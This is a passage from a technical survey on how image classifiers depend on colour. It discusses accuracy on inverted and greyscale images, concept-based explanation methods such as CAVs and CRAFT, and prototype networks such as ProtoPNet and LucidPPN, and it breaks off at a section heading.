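The eight-layer network had the same design for photographs and signs, so architecture does not explain the difference. But the data sets also differ in their number of classes and in how their objects contrast with the background. A photograph collection may include both dark aeroplanes against a bright sky and white ones against a deep blue sky. The network could then learn from this variation in brightness to recognise objects both darker and lighter than their background, whether or not hue varied.

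Le and Kayal provide a more direct test because they added colour variation to the same photographs. This raised accuracy on negatives from 32.7 to 51.3 per cent and barely changed accuracy on the originals. Varied colours therefore seem to help, as Hosseini and colleagues proposed, but much of the loss in accuracy remains.

Training on other kinds of variation can reduce accuracy on negatives. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored digits to the MNIST training set, accuracy on negatives fell from 34.7 to 12.4 per cent, although accuracy on ordinary digits stayed the same. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. Accuracy on negatives also tended to fall as training continued, which they interpret as overfitting to the ordinary images.

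Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether a network that learns to ignore inversion in some classes also ignores it in another. They trained a network on ordinary images of all ten MNIST digits and on negatives of nine of them, then tested it on negatives of the tenth. They did this for each digit in turn, and accuracy averaged 97.7 per cent, compared with 28.3 per cent for a network trained without negatives. On CIFAR-10 the same method raised accuracy from 38.7 to 75.8 per cent.

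The test negatives came from photographs and digits whose ordinary versions were in the training set, so accuracy might be lower on negatives of new images. But the network had never seen a negative of the tenth class, so it must have transferred something it learned from the other classes.

This transfer depended on batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the average and spread of each batch of images. Without it, accuracy on the tenth digit was zero. One likely reason is that a light background had itself become a shortcut. All the negatives in training showed the other nine digits, so a light background there always meant that the digit was not the tenth.

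A similar problem appeared when the researchers trained the network on both digits and letters. Training on ordinary digits, ordinary letters and negative letters raised accuracy on negative digits from 29.1 to 99.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to zero when the training set included only 10 to 100 negative letters. The network may have learned from these few examples that a light background indicates a letter. Adding random noise images and their negatives did not help, which suggests that the network needed recognisable shapes.

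Networks can also learn to use polarity to choose a label. In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues labelled each training negative as the next digit, so a negative 3 counted as a 4. The network scored 99.5 per cent on ordinary digits and gave 99.5 per cent of the negatives their new labels. Three networks with the same accuracy on ordinary digits therefore scored 0 per cent on correctly labelled negatives after training with relabelled negatives, 28.3 per cent after training without negatives, and 99.5 per cent after training with correctly labelled ones.

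### Vision-language models

Inversion still reduces the accuracy of recent models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open-weight vision-language models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about images. On MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, their accuracy averaged about 88 per cent with the original images. It fell by 3.2 points when the images were either converted to greyscale or had their colour channels swapped, and by 10.1 points when the colours were inverted. Turning the images upside down reduced accuracy by a similar amount, 10.3 points.

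On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic subjects, inversion reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points. The loss was smaller than on MMBench partly because the models relied less on the pictures. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 46.7 on MMBench. Inversion thus removed about 12 per cent of the benefit of having a picture on MMMU-Pro and 22 per cent on MMBench, a smaller proportional difference than between the raw losses.

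Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception tasks depend on absolute colour relationships, but given their results, the reversal of light and dark is a likelier explanation for most of the lost accuracy. Swapping colour channels also produces the wrong colours, yet it reduced accuracy less than a third as much as inversion did. This comparison is not conclusive, because the two operations change hues by different amounts. The test also differs from plain classification, because the question and answer options provide clues.

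### Reading the three versions together

Singh and colleagues used channel swaps instead of negatives because swaps alter the distribution of the images less. Researchers who use negatives can separate the effects of hue and luminance by reversing each alone and both together, as Kemp and colleagues did with faces. The table applies these reversals to the dull red pixel from the start, where x is the old channel value and Y is the luminance.

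| Version | Rule | Pixel | Luminance | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | (120, 80, 70) | 90.8 | 12° |
| Only colour reversed | 2Y − x | (62, 102, 112) | 90.8 | 192° |
| Only luminance reversed | x + 255 − 2Y | (193, 153, 143) | 164.2 | 12° |
| Negative | 255 − x | (135, 175, 185) | 164.2 | 192° |

If accuracy falls when only the luminance is reversed, the network's predictions depend on which areas are light and which are dark. If it falls when only the colour is reversed, the network probably depends on colour, although edges within single channels may also have changed. Both reversals require strong colours to be clipped, so it is worth checking how many pixels are clipped.

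A classifier that does well on greyscale images may still fail on negatives because their colours mislead it. It may follow colour when colour is present and use shape only when colour is missing, as the best classifier in the berry model does. The colour reversal in the last two columns below helps to distinguish such a classifier from one that fails because light and dark are swapped.

| Accuracy falls on | Possible causes | If it also falls when only colour is reversed | If it holds when only colour is reversed |
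|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale only | Missing contrast between colours, or unfamiliar grey images | The network may use contrast within single channels, which inversion keeps but colour reversal can alter | The network may use contrast between colours without needing particular hues |
| Negatives only | Swapped light and dark, changed overall brightness, or misleading colours | Wrong colours probably mislead the network, although it can manage without colour | Light and dark are the likelier cause, and the failure is not evidence of a colour shortcut |
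| Both | Missing colour or edges in grey, with wrong colours or swapped light and dark in the negative | The network probably depends on particular colours, and reversing only luminance shows whether light and dark matter too | Lost contrast probably explains the failure in grey, and swapped light and dark the failure on negatives |

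## Comparing concepts across colour versions of the same images

Accuracy on altered images shows whether a classifier depends on colour, but not which features it loses or keeps. A network that still recognises most strawberries in grey may have always relied on the leaves and seeds, or may have used them only when the red was gone. Comparing the network's concepts across the colour versions can help distinguish these cases. A concept is a direction or component in a network's internal activations that corresponds to a recognisable visual property, such as redness or a pattern of seeds.

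Heatmaps, a more common kind of explanation, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. They are less useful here because colour and texture occupy the same place. If a heatmap highlights the skin of a strawberry, either the red or the seeds could be the reason. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes the same difficulty with pictures of cats and dogs, where the highlighted region did not show whether head shape, ears, fur colour or something else had changed the prediction. Altered images can help to identify which property was responsible.

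### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a property that the tester chooses in advance. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, set out how it works. To make a vector for redness, the tester collects some images that contain red surfaces and a random selection of other images. These are the probe images. The tester runs them through the network, records the activations **a** at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups:

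**a** · **v** + b > 0 for images with the concept

**a** · **v** + b ≤ 0 for images without it

The vector **v** is the CAV. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the red images. For a new image, **a** · **v** + b measures how closely the layer's activations resemble those of the red examples. The separation is rarely perfect, and Nicolson and colleagues give a typical accuracy of 80 to 95 per cent.

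A layer can contain information about redness that the network never uses. To test for use, the tester shifts the activations slightly in the direction of **v** and checks whether the score for a class rises. If h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the class score, the effect on image x is

S(x) = ∇h(**a**) · **v**

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. The tester compares it with the scores of random vectors, since an irrelevant concept should score about 50 per cent. In Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke's *Probing the Probes* (2025), moving a ResNet-50's activations in the direction of a "dog" vector raised the predictions for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, and those for most other classes close to 50 per cent of the time.

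The TCAV score measures how often a concept's effect is positive, not how large the effect is. A concept could lose nine tenths of its influence in greyscale and keep the same score, so a comparison between colour versions should also include the average of S.

*Best of both worlds* (2021) compared colour with other named concepts for a zebra classifier and found that the classifier relied mostly on stripes and the presence of an animal. Colour seemed to matter little, although more colourful images appeared to make a "zebra" prediction less likely.

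The vector for a named concept may represent more than the name suggests. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled, and give the example of a "striped" vector that also encodes red. In a colour test, the "striped" score would then be lower on grey images even though the stripes were still there. To study entanglement, they built Elements, a set of artificial images in which researchers control each object's colour, brightness, shape, texture and other properties. With photographs, a tester could reduce entanglement by including every striped example in several colours.

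### Finding concepts automatically

A tester who names the concepts in advance may overlook the one that matters. CRAFT, a method from Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, finds them in the activations instead. For the class "strawberry", it takes the images that the network labels as strawberries, including any that it labels wrongly, and cuts them into crops. The activations of n crops at one layer form a table A with n rows and p columns, one column for each channel of the layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

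A ≈ UW

No entry in U or W may be negative. Each row of W is a concept, a pattern of activation across the p channels, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. Suppose a layer has three channels and the concepts are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (2, 3, 5) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. Because no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other, which tends to produce parts that people recognise.

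People name each concept by looking at the image crops where it is most present. In one example from Fel and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two concepts that most influenced the label looked like dirt, which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow.

To analyse a new image, the tester keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the image's activations. CRAFT measures importance by multiplying these amounts by many different sets of random numbers between 0 and 1 and recording how the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that would remain if the other concepts stayed fixed. It includes the concept's interactions with the others and is close to zero if the network does not use the concept.

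Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people to predict a classifier's answers. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, chosen to test whether people could find bias, participants who saw CRAFT explanations were right 95.5 per cent of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9 per cent for those who saw none. Neither CRAFT nor any other method tested helped participants to predict the answers of a classifier of kit foxes and red foxes.

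### Two ways to compare the versions

A single measure of how far the activations move is not enough to compare concepts across colour versions. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 between the embeddings of artworks and those of their grey versions. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by 45 per cent of their length, which is enough that one concept could be lost completely.

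The simpler form of the comparison learns the concepts once, from the originals, and measures them in the copies:

1. Select images that the network labels "strawberry" in their original colours, and use the same images in every version.
2. Cut them into crops, factorise the activations and name each concept from the crops that contain most of it.
3. Make greyscale and inverted copies and crop them at the same positions.
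4. Keep W fixed and calculate how much of each concept the copies contain. Record the error too, meaning the part of the activations that the concepts cannot reproduce.
5. Set each concept to zero in turn and record how far the probability of "strawberry" falls. This fall is the concept's importance.
6. Compare the importance of each concept across the versions, and count a change as real only if it is larger than a stated tolerance.

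The tester has to use the same images throughout the comparison. If the tester instead took only the images that the network still labels "strawberry" in greyscale, the berries that it recognised only by their red skin would drop out, and the network would seem less dependent on colour than it is. A CAV can replace the factorisation in step 2, with **a** · **v** + b as the amount of the concept and S as its effect.

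Fixed concepts cannot reveal a feature that appears only in the altered images. For example, a grey strawberry might activate channels that normally respond to pebbles, and no concept learned from red strawberries would represent that activation. A larger error in step 4 suggests that this has happened.

But a small error does not guarantee that the concepts contain the information the network uses to classify images. When *FACE* (2025) replaced a ResNet-34's activations with versions reconstructed from CRAFT's concepts, the network's accuracy for the class "train" was only 40 per cent. The tester should therefore pass the reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and check, for each colour version, that this does not change its predictions. Some loss is hard to avoid. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that any simplification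 made for interpretability makes an explanation less faithful to the network.

The other form rediscovers the concepts in each version:

1. Use the same images and crop positions as before.
2. Factorise the activations of each version separately, with the same number of concepts.
3. Pair each concept from the originals with the most similar one from the copies, using the cosine similarity of their vectors.
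4. Check that paired concepts are strongest in the same crops.
5. Treat a concept without a close partner as lost if it comes from the originals and as new if it comes from the copies. Compare the importance of the rest.

This can detect the pebble feature, but it is less stable. The factorisation may combine red skin and seeds into one concept for the originals but produce a concept for seeds alone for the grey copies. The resulting match is mediocre and hard to interpret. The check in step 4 does not solve this, because red skin and seeds mostly appear in the same crops. It seems sensible to use fixed concepts for the main comparison and rediscovered ones to look for features it missed.

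Both forms need a tolerance, because the results vary even between runs on the same images. Fel and colleagues point out that a table of activations generally has more than one factorisation, and that the usual algorithm finds only a local optimum. To measure this variation, the tester can repeat the analysis on the original images, say ten times with different starting values and crops, which gives 45 pairs of runs to compare. If a concept's importance differs by less than 0.04 in 95 per cent of the pairs, 0.04 is a reasonable tolerance for that concept. The tester can also use these runs to set a threshold for matching concepts, by measuring how similar two versions of one concept are when no colours have changed.

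### A worked example

The following invented numbers show the importance of four concepts in a strawberry classifier. Importance is the average fall in the probability of "strawberry" when the tester removes the concept. The tolerance is 0.04 for all four.

| Concept | Original | Greyscale | Inverted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf outline | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Colour-invariant |
| Red surface | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Colour-dependent |
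| Seed texture | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.12 | Polarity-dependent, not colour-dependent |
| Green background | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Colour-dependent |

The leaf outline's importance changes by at most 0.02, which is within the tolerance. The red surface loses nearly all of its importance in both copies, as expected if the concept represents redness. Seed texture keeps its importance in the grey copy but loses most of it in the negative, which swaps light and dark.

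The negative also turns the berry cyan, so the wrong hue could still explain the drop in the importance of seed texture. A negative of the greyscale copy would test this, because it has no hue. If the importance of seed texture is also about 0.12 in that version, swapping light and dark is enough to explain the drop.

Comparisons across versions also need a common scale, such as the fall in probability used here or each concept's variance divided by the total variance on the originals. Sobol indices divide by the total variance of the class score, so if the tester calculates them separately for each version, losing one concept raises the indices of the others. Dividing each number in the table by its column total has a similar effect. The leaf outline would rise from 0.15 to 0.25 in grey and 0.46 in the negative, although its effect on the answer hardly changed.

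Removing one concept at a time can make important concepts look unimportant. If either the red surface or the seeds would be enough for a confident answer, removing only one of them changes little. In grey, the seeds would then seem to gain importance because the red is no longer there to replace them. The Sobol method can detect this redundancy because it varies all concepts together, so both measures are worth calculating.

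### Colour-dependent concepts and shortcuts

The test gives the red surface and the green background the same label, although only the red is part of a ripe strawberry. The green comes from the fields where photographers found most of the training berries, and it will be missing from a strawberry on a white plate. The comparison therefore finds possible colour shortcuts. To decide which of them are shortcuts, the tester needs to know about the objects and where the classifier will be used.

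In *Cluster Paths* (2025), CRAFT gave high importance to warm, yellow and pink concepts in a hair-colour classifier. That would make sense if they all came from hair, but the top concepts also included yellow walls and dark backgrounds. In one group of images with warm colours, the network mislabelled some brown-haired people as blond. A greyscale test would probably classify both yellow hair and yellow walls as colour-dependent, although only the hair's colour is relevant to the task.

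*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates part of this judgement. It sorts the concepts in a data set into "target" concepts, which are essential to recognising a class, and "context" concepts, which accompany it. It calls a context concept a bias if it is unusually strong in images of the class. For example, about 75 per cent of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches, so sand may be a bias concept for that class.

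To separate target from context, Choi and Lim hide the region where a concept appears and measure how much CLIP's match between the image and the class name weakens. They also measure how much of the match remains when only that region is visible. This should work for the green background, which occupies a separate region. It is less suited to separating red skin from seed texture, because hiding one also hides the other. The method also describes the data set, so a given classifier may not use the bias concepts identified.

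### Parts of the design that researchers have tested

No published study appears to compare a classifier's concepts on original, greyscale and inverted copies of the same images. Researchers have tested the parts of the design above separately, but nobody has yet shown how well they work together.

The closest precedent is the greyscale test of GoogLeNet by Alsallakh and colleagues. They inspected the features behind the classes that depended on colour, but did not measure how each feature's importance changed between versions of the images or use colour-inverted images.

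*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that factorisation can find a colour shortcut. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues trained small networks on digits whose colour matched the label 95 per cent of the time, and factorised the activations much as CRAFT does. To check the result, they estimated the direction in the activations that represented the planted colour, and counted a concept as aligned with it if the cosine similarity was at least 0.55. They found aligned concepts in networks trained with the planted cue but not in those trained without it. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

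They also proposed a score for finding shortcuts without knowing in advance what they are. Suppose a network has learned to associate red with the digit 1. It may fail to recognise a cyan 1, and the small change in activations that would best correct this error adds the red concept. If it mistakes a red 4 for a 1, the correction removes the red concept. The score is high when corrections consistently add a concept to images of a class that the network missed and remove it from images that the network wrongly assigned to that class. A real feature of the class, such as the shape of a 1, should score lower because the cyan 1 already has it.

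The score needs only ordinary class labels and some misclassified images. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, concepts that scored above 0.55 reliably corresponded to background. Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts raised accuracy by up to 17.9 percentage points on the group of birds that the network recognised worst. The evidence is weaker for more abstract cues. In a test with celebrity photographs, where gender was the misleading cue for hair colour, the concepts identified by the score were only weakly correlated with gender. False alarms are also possible. Vitry and colleagues report only that no concept in the unbiased digit networks scored above 0.7, and since their threshold is 0.55, some concepts in those networks could still have been flagged.

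A tester could combine this score with the colour comparison. A concept that disappears in the greyscale versions and also has a high score is a stronger candidate for a colour shortcut than one that meets only one condition.

### How stable concept vectors are in greyscale

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured directly how greyscale conversion affects concept vectors. They used everyday objects such as cars, dogs and buildings as concepts and recorded the change in a ResNet-50's activations, Δ**z**, when an image turned grey. For a concept vector **v** of length 1, their robustness score is

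R = 1 − average of |**v** · Δ**z**| / ‖Δ**z**‖

The measure is 1 if the activations move at right angles to the concept vector, which leaves the amount of the concept unchanged, and 0 if they move only along it. The table gives the results for four of the ten methods used to find the vectors. Two of these use outlines of the objects. "Pooled" means that the vector does not depend on where in the image a feature appears. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

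| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Robustness to greyscale | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.975 | 0.908 |
| Object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Object outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Across all ten methods, robustness to greyscale ranged from 0.967 to 0.993. A randomly chosen vector would score higher, at about 0.997, because the layer used has about 100,000 activations and almost any two directions in a space with that many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The linear classifier's 0.982 therefore means that greyscale moves the activations about seven times as much along the concept vector as along a random one.

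The score also divides by the size of the change, so it does not show how far the activations moved. If one image's activations move ten times as far as another's in the same direction, both images get the same score, but the first may lose the concept altogether. A comparison of colour versions should report **v** · Δ**z** itself, relative to the usual gap between images with and without the concept.

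The drop in accuracy on random backgrounds suggests that a vector may not represent the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this by training a probe for a concept such as "horse", collecting the images without horses that it wrongly accepted, and training a second probe with only those as its positive examples. Although their positive examples never contained the real concept, the second probes identified it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent across 148 concepts, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes. A "car" vector that remains stable in greyscale may therefore do so partly because it represents roads and buildings.

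Chen and colleagues converted photographs of objects in their usual and altered colours to greyscale. Their probes could hardly recover the altered colours from a network's activations, but could still recover the objects' typical colours. A "red" vector learned from ordinary photographs may therefore partly represent things that are usually red, such as strawberries, and could remain detectable in greyscale images for that reason. Using the same objects in several colours as probe images should reduce this risk.

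### Dependence on the probe images

The choice of probe images can change a concept vector almost completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once from the ADE20k photo collection and once from Pascal. The vectors identified their concepts fairly well within each collection, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078. For "ceiling" it was 0.267, and for "rock" it was −0.024.

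This matters most when the tester relearns the concepts in each colour version. Low similarity between a "seed texture" vector learned from colour images and one learned from grey images could easily come from the probe images rather than the loss of colour. Using copies of the same photographs removes differences in content, but the copies still differ in contrast and in how closely they resemble the network's training images. It is safer to apply both vectors to the same images and check whether they pick out the same ones.

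Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, which is another reason to learn concepts from the original images. In their study, participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 57 per cent when it used 32. Most preferred no more than 32. Comparing three colour versions triples the numbers to read, so a short list is preferable.

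### Tests of invariance

If a network gives the same answer for two versions of an image, its explanations should arguably agree as well. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this idea into a test. For an explanation e of an image x and a set G of alterations, the invariance score is the average similarity between the explanation of each altered image and that of the original:

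Inv = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)]

For concepts, e is a list of which ones are present, and s is the share of the list that agrees. Suppose four concepts are present in a strawberry image, and G contains the original order of the colour channels and two swaps. If both swaps remove the concepts "red surface" and "green background", the similarities are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.67.

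Equivariance is the corresponding test for explanations that should change with the image. When an image shifts to the right, its heatmap should shift too. Colour changes leave objects in place, so the heatmap should not move. But if the heatmap assigns importance to each colour channel separately, swapping two channels in the image should also swap their importance values.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested shifts, rotations, reflections and reorderings, but not changes of colour. Their theory also requires changes that can be undone, such as channel swaps and inversion. Greyscale conversion cannot be undone because it discards hue, so the theoretical guarantees do not apply to grey images, although the score is still easy to calculate.

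Their results suggest choosing the layer with care, because concept explanations were reliably invariant only at layers whose own activations stayed the same under the alteration. An early layer may respond differently to a red and a grey berry even if later layers cancel the difference, so a concept could depend on colour at one layer but not at another. Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that explanations can change considerably when a network's predictions are almost invariant, so similar accuracy in colour and grey does not guarantee similar explanations.

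They show that averaging an explanation over all versions of an image makes it invariant. This helps remove noise, but here it would hide the differences the comparison is meant to find. A low score is not necessarily a fault, because if the network depends on red, an accurate explanation has to change when the red disappears.

### Explanations that follow brightness

Some explanations depend more on how an image looks than on what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label. In another set, half of each had it, and a third had none. Networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their score for separating cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark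 no longer predicted the label (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Five common heatmap methods did not reflect this difference. On test images with a watermark, they gave the marked area about twice the average importance, whichever set the network had been trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

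Clark and colleagues' lightness study is closer to a test of colour versions. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and represented each by hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened a quarter, so lightness did not help predict the label. Networks trained on the first set again learned the shortcut, and their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on images without the link between lightness and class.

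For four of the five methods, the share of importance assigned to lightness rose for brighter test images and fell for darker ones, regardless of the training set. Someone who looked only at these explanations could mistake the brightness of the test images for the network's reliance on lightness.

The researchers also repeated the watermark study with the scale of pixel values reversed, so that 0 was the brightest and 1 the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and newly trained networks classified them about as well as before. Two methods still gave the bright watermark more importance than the same area without it, but two others gave it less. A difference between the heatmaps of an image and its negative could therefore come from the size of the pixel values alone.

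Clark and colleagues tested pixel heatmaps, not concepts, so their results do not show that CRAFT or concept vectors have the same fault. CRAFT's own heatmaps may be affected because they use related methods. Concept importance based on changes in the class score is less directly exposed to the fault, but a brighter image could still produce larger activations and so appear to contain more of a concept.

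A second network can serve as a control. The tester trains it on the same photographs with randomly changed colours, so that colour no longer predicts the label, and repeats the comparison. If the "red surface" concept loses as much importance in grey for this network as for the original one, the altered images or the method probably caused the loss. A loss in only the original network is much better evidence that it learned to use red.

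## Prototype explanations that separate colour from shape

Concept discovery interprets a network's features after training, whereas a prototype network is built to classify images through comparisons that people can recognise. It learns prototypes, which are patches from the training images, then scores how closely parts of a new image resemble them and adds up the scores for each class. For a strawberry, the explanation might be that one patch looks like the skin of a training strawberry and another looks like its leaves. But this does not show whether the skin matched because it was red or because it had seeds. Researchers have tried to find out by altering the images and by building networks that process colour separately.

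### How a prototype network classifies

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the model for many later prototype networks, and tested it on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a list of numbers that describes one region. Each prototype is a list of the same length. If d is the distance between a prototype and the cell closest to it, their similarity is

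g = ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. With ε = 0.0001, for example, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for each species.

Each species has ten prototypes. During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that people can look at it. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity score of 6.499 with a prototype of a head, and its wing had a score of 4.392 with a prototype of a wing. The accuracy of ProtoPNet versions based on six standard networks was between 3.5 points lower and 2.9 points higher than that of the same networks without prototypes.

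### What a matching patch does not explain

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype networks and lists among the open problems that a match does not specify whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. One response, in *This Looks Like Those*, is to show several example patches for each prototype, which helps if the examples differ. Red feet of several shapes would suggest that the network responds to red. But if every strawberry in the training set is red and has seeds, extra examples don't show whether the network is matching the colour or the seeds.

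A prototype explanation can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, heavily compressed the training photographs of half the bird species, so that faint compression marks became a clue to the species. When they replaced correctly classified compressed test images with the uncompressed originals, the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. The explanation showed only matching parts of birds, with no sign that the compression marks mattered. Colour is easier to see than compression marks, but a patch that shows a red head still does not reveal how much the red contributed.

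### Altering one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, applied the logic of altered images to single prototypes. They changed an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and measured how far its similarity to a prototype fell. If g is the similarity for the original image and ĝ the similarity for the altered one, then

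Local importance = g − ĝ

Suppose a strawberry scores 5.0 against a prototype of red skin with seeds. If the score falls to 2.0 when the hue changes and to 4.5 when a filter smooths the texture, the importance of hue is 3.0 and that of texture is 0.5. ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities to get a class score, so the effect of either change on that score is the sum of each prototype's importance multiplied by its weight.

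The local score explains one match in one image. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average over the N training images:

Global importance = (1/N) Σ (g − ĝ)

The final version of the paper replaces this plain average with a weighted mean. Weighting can matter a lot because most training images show other species and may match the prototype poorly. Similarity cannot fall below zero, so an image that starts at 0.3 can lose at most 0.3. Many such images would pull the average towards zero, even for a prototype that depends strongly on colour.

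The scores also depend on how strongly the images are altered. At first the researchers turned every hue by 180 degrees. They later chose milder changes, since extreme ones can produce unfamiliar images that make the network respond erratically. They tuned all five alterations to move the network's internal features by the same average distance. The resulting hue shift was at most 36 degrees, enough to turn red into orange or pink. A low score for hue therefore means that the match tolerates a small shift, and a blue berry might still fail to match.

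After training on the 5,994 training images in CUB, ProtoPNet classified 78.3 per cent of the 5,794 test images correctly. Most of its 2,000 prototypes had positive global scores for all five properties, so the size of a score is more informative than its sign. Saturation and contrast had small effects throughout. The effects of shape, texture and especially hue varied widely between prototypes, so an average over the whole network would hide the prototypes that depend on colour.

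For two of the prototypes, looking at the image patch alone would have suggested the wrong property. One shows the webbed red feet of a water bird. Hue had by far the highest importance and shape had little, although a person might expect the prototype to respond to the webbing. The test images of other species that matched it best had red feet without webbing, which supports the importance scores. The other prototype shows a red eye, yet hue had low importance. Its best matches in other species included birds with black eyes, and the matches shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

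These checks against natural photographs are the best evidence for the method, though they cover only a few prototypes. The statistical check is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues report no significant difference between global scores from the training and test images, but their p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate a difference. Correlating the two sets of scores would better test whether each prototype's explanation holds for new images.

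Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Four prototypes of the white pelican look much alike, but two depend on hue, one on texture and one on shape and contrast. The researchers consider this reasonable given the bird's white plumage. But a hue shift leaves white unchanged, so hue must matter because of something else in the picture, such as the pelican's orange beak, a slight tint in the feathers or the background.

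### LucidPPN: separate branches for colour and shape

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025) separates colour from shape by using a network with two branches. One branch receives a greyscale version of the image, made with the usual luminance formula, and can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives a colour copy shrunk to the size of the first branch's output grid and processes each cell separately, so it can use the approximate colour of each small region but cannot detect outlines or patterns.

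For each part of each class, such as the head of a cardinal, both branches give every cell a score between 0 and 1. If s is the greyscale branch's score and c the colour branch's score for the same cell, then

Part score = the largest value of s × c over all cells

Class score = the average of the part scores

For a photograph of a lazuli bunting, the network gave these scores to four parts:

| Part | Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
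|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.86. No score exceeds 1, so colour can weaken a shape match but not strengthen it, and a colour score near zero cancels even a perfect shape match.

During training, a second network divides objects into parts and keeps the prototypes aligned, so that the first prototype of every bird species might be the head and the second the wing. A separate term in the training objective rewards correct classification by the greyscale branch alone, which discourages the network from relying mainly on colour.

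Pach and colleagues trained LucidPPN on images of birds, car models, dog breeds and flowers. They compared it with other prototype networks, including PIP-Net (2023), which shows each prototype as its ten best-matching patches. They also trained a single-branch network with the same design as LucidPPN's greyscale branch, but on colour images.

| Network | Birds | Dogs | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
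| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 77.4% | 86.1% | 92.1% |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 71.7% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 80.8% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 79.4% | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| LucidPPN, colour branch sees only hue | 81.1% | 79.5% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch alone | 80.1% | 79.0% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Single branch with colour images | 86.6% | 82.7% | 91.9% | 95.6% |

LucidPPN did best of the prototype networks on cars and flowers but not on birds or dogs. ProtoPool had an advantage on birds, because it started from a network pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. The single-branch network is a fairer comparison for measuring the effect of separating colour from shape. LucidPPN scored 5.1 points lower than that network on birds, 3.3 lower on dogs and less than 1 lower on cars and flowers.

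### What the branches show about colour

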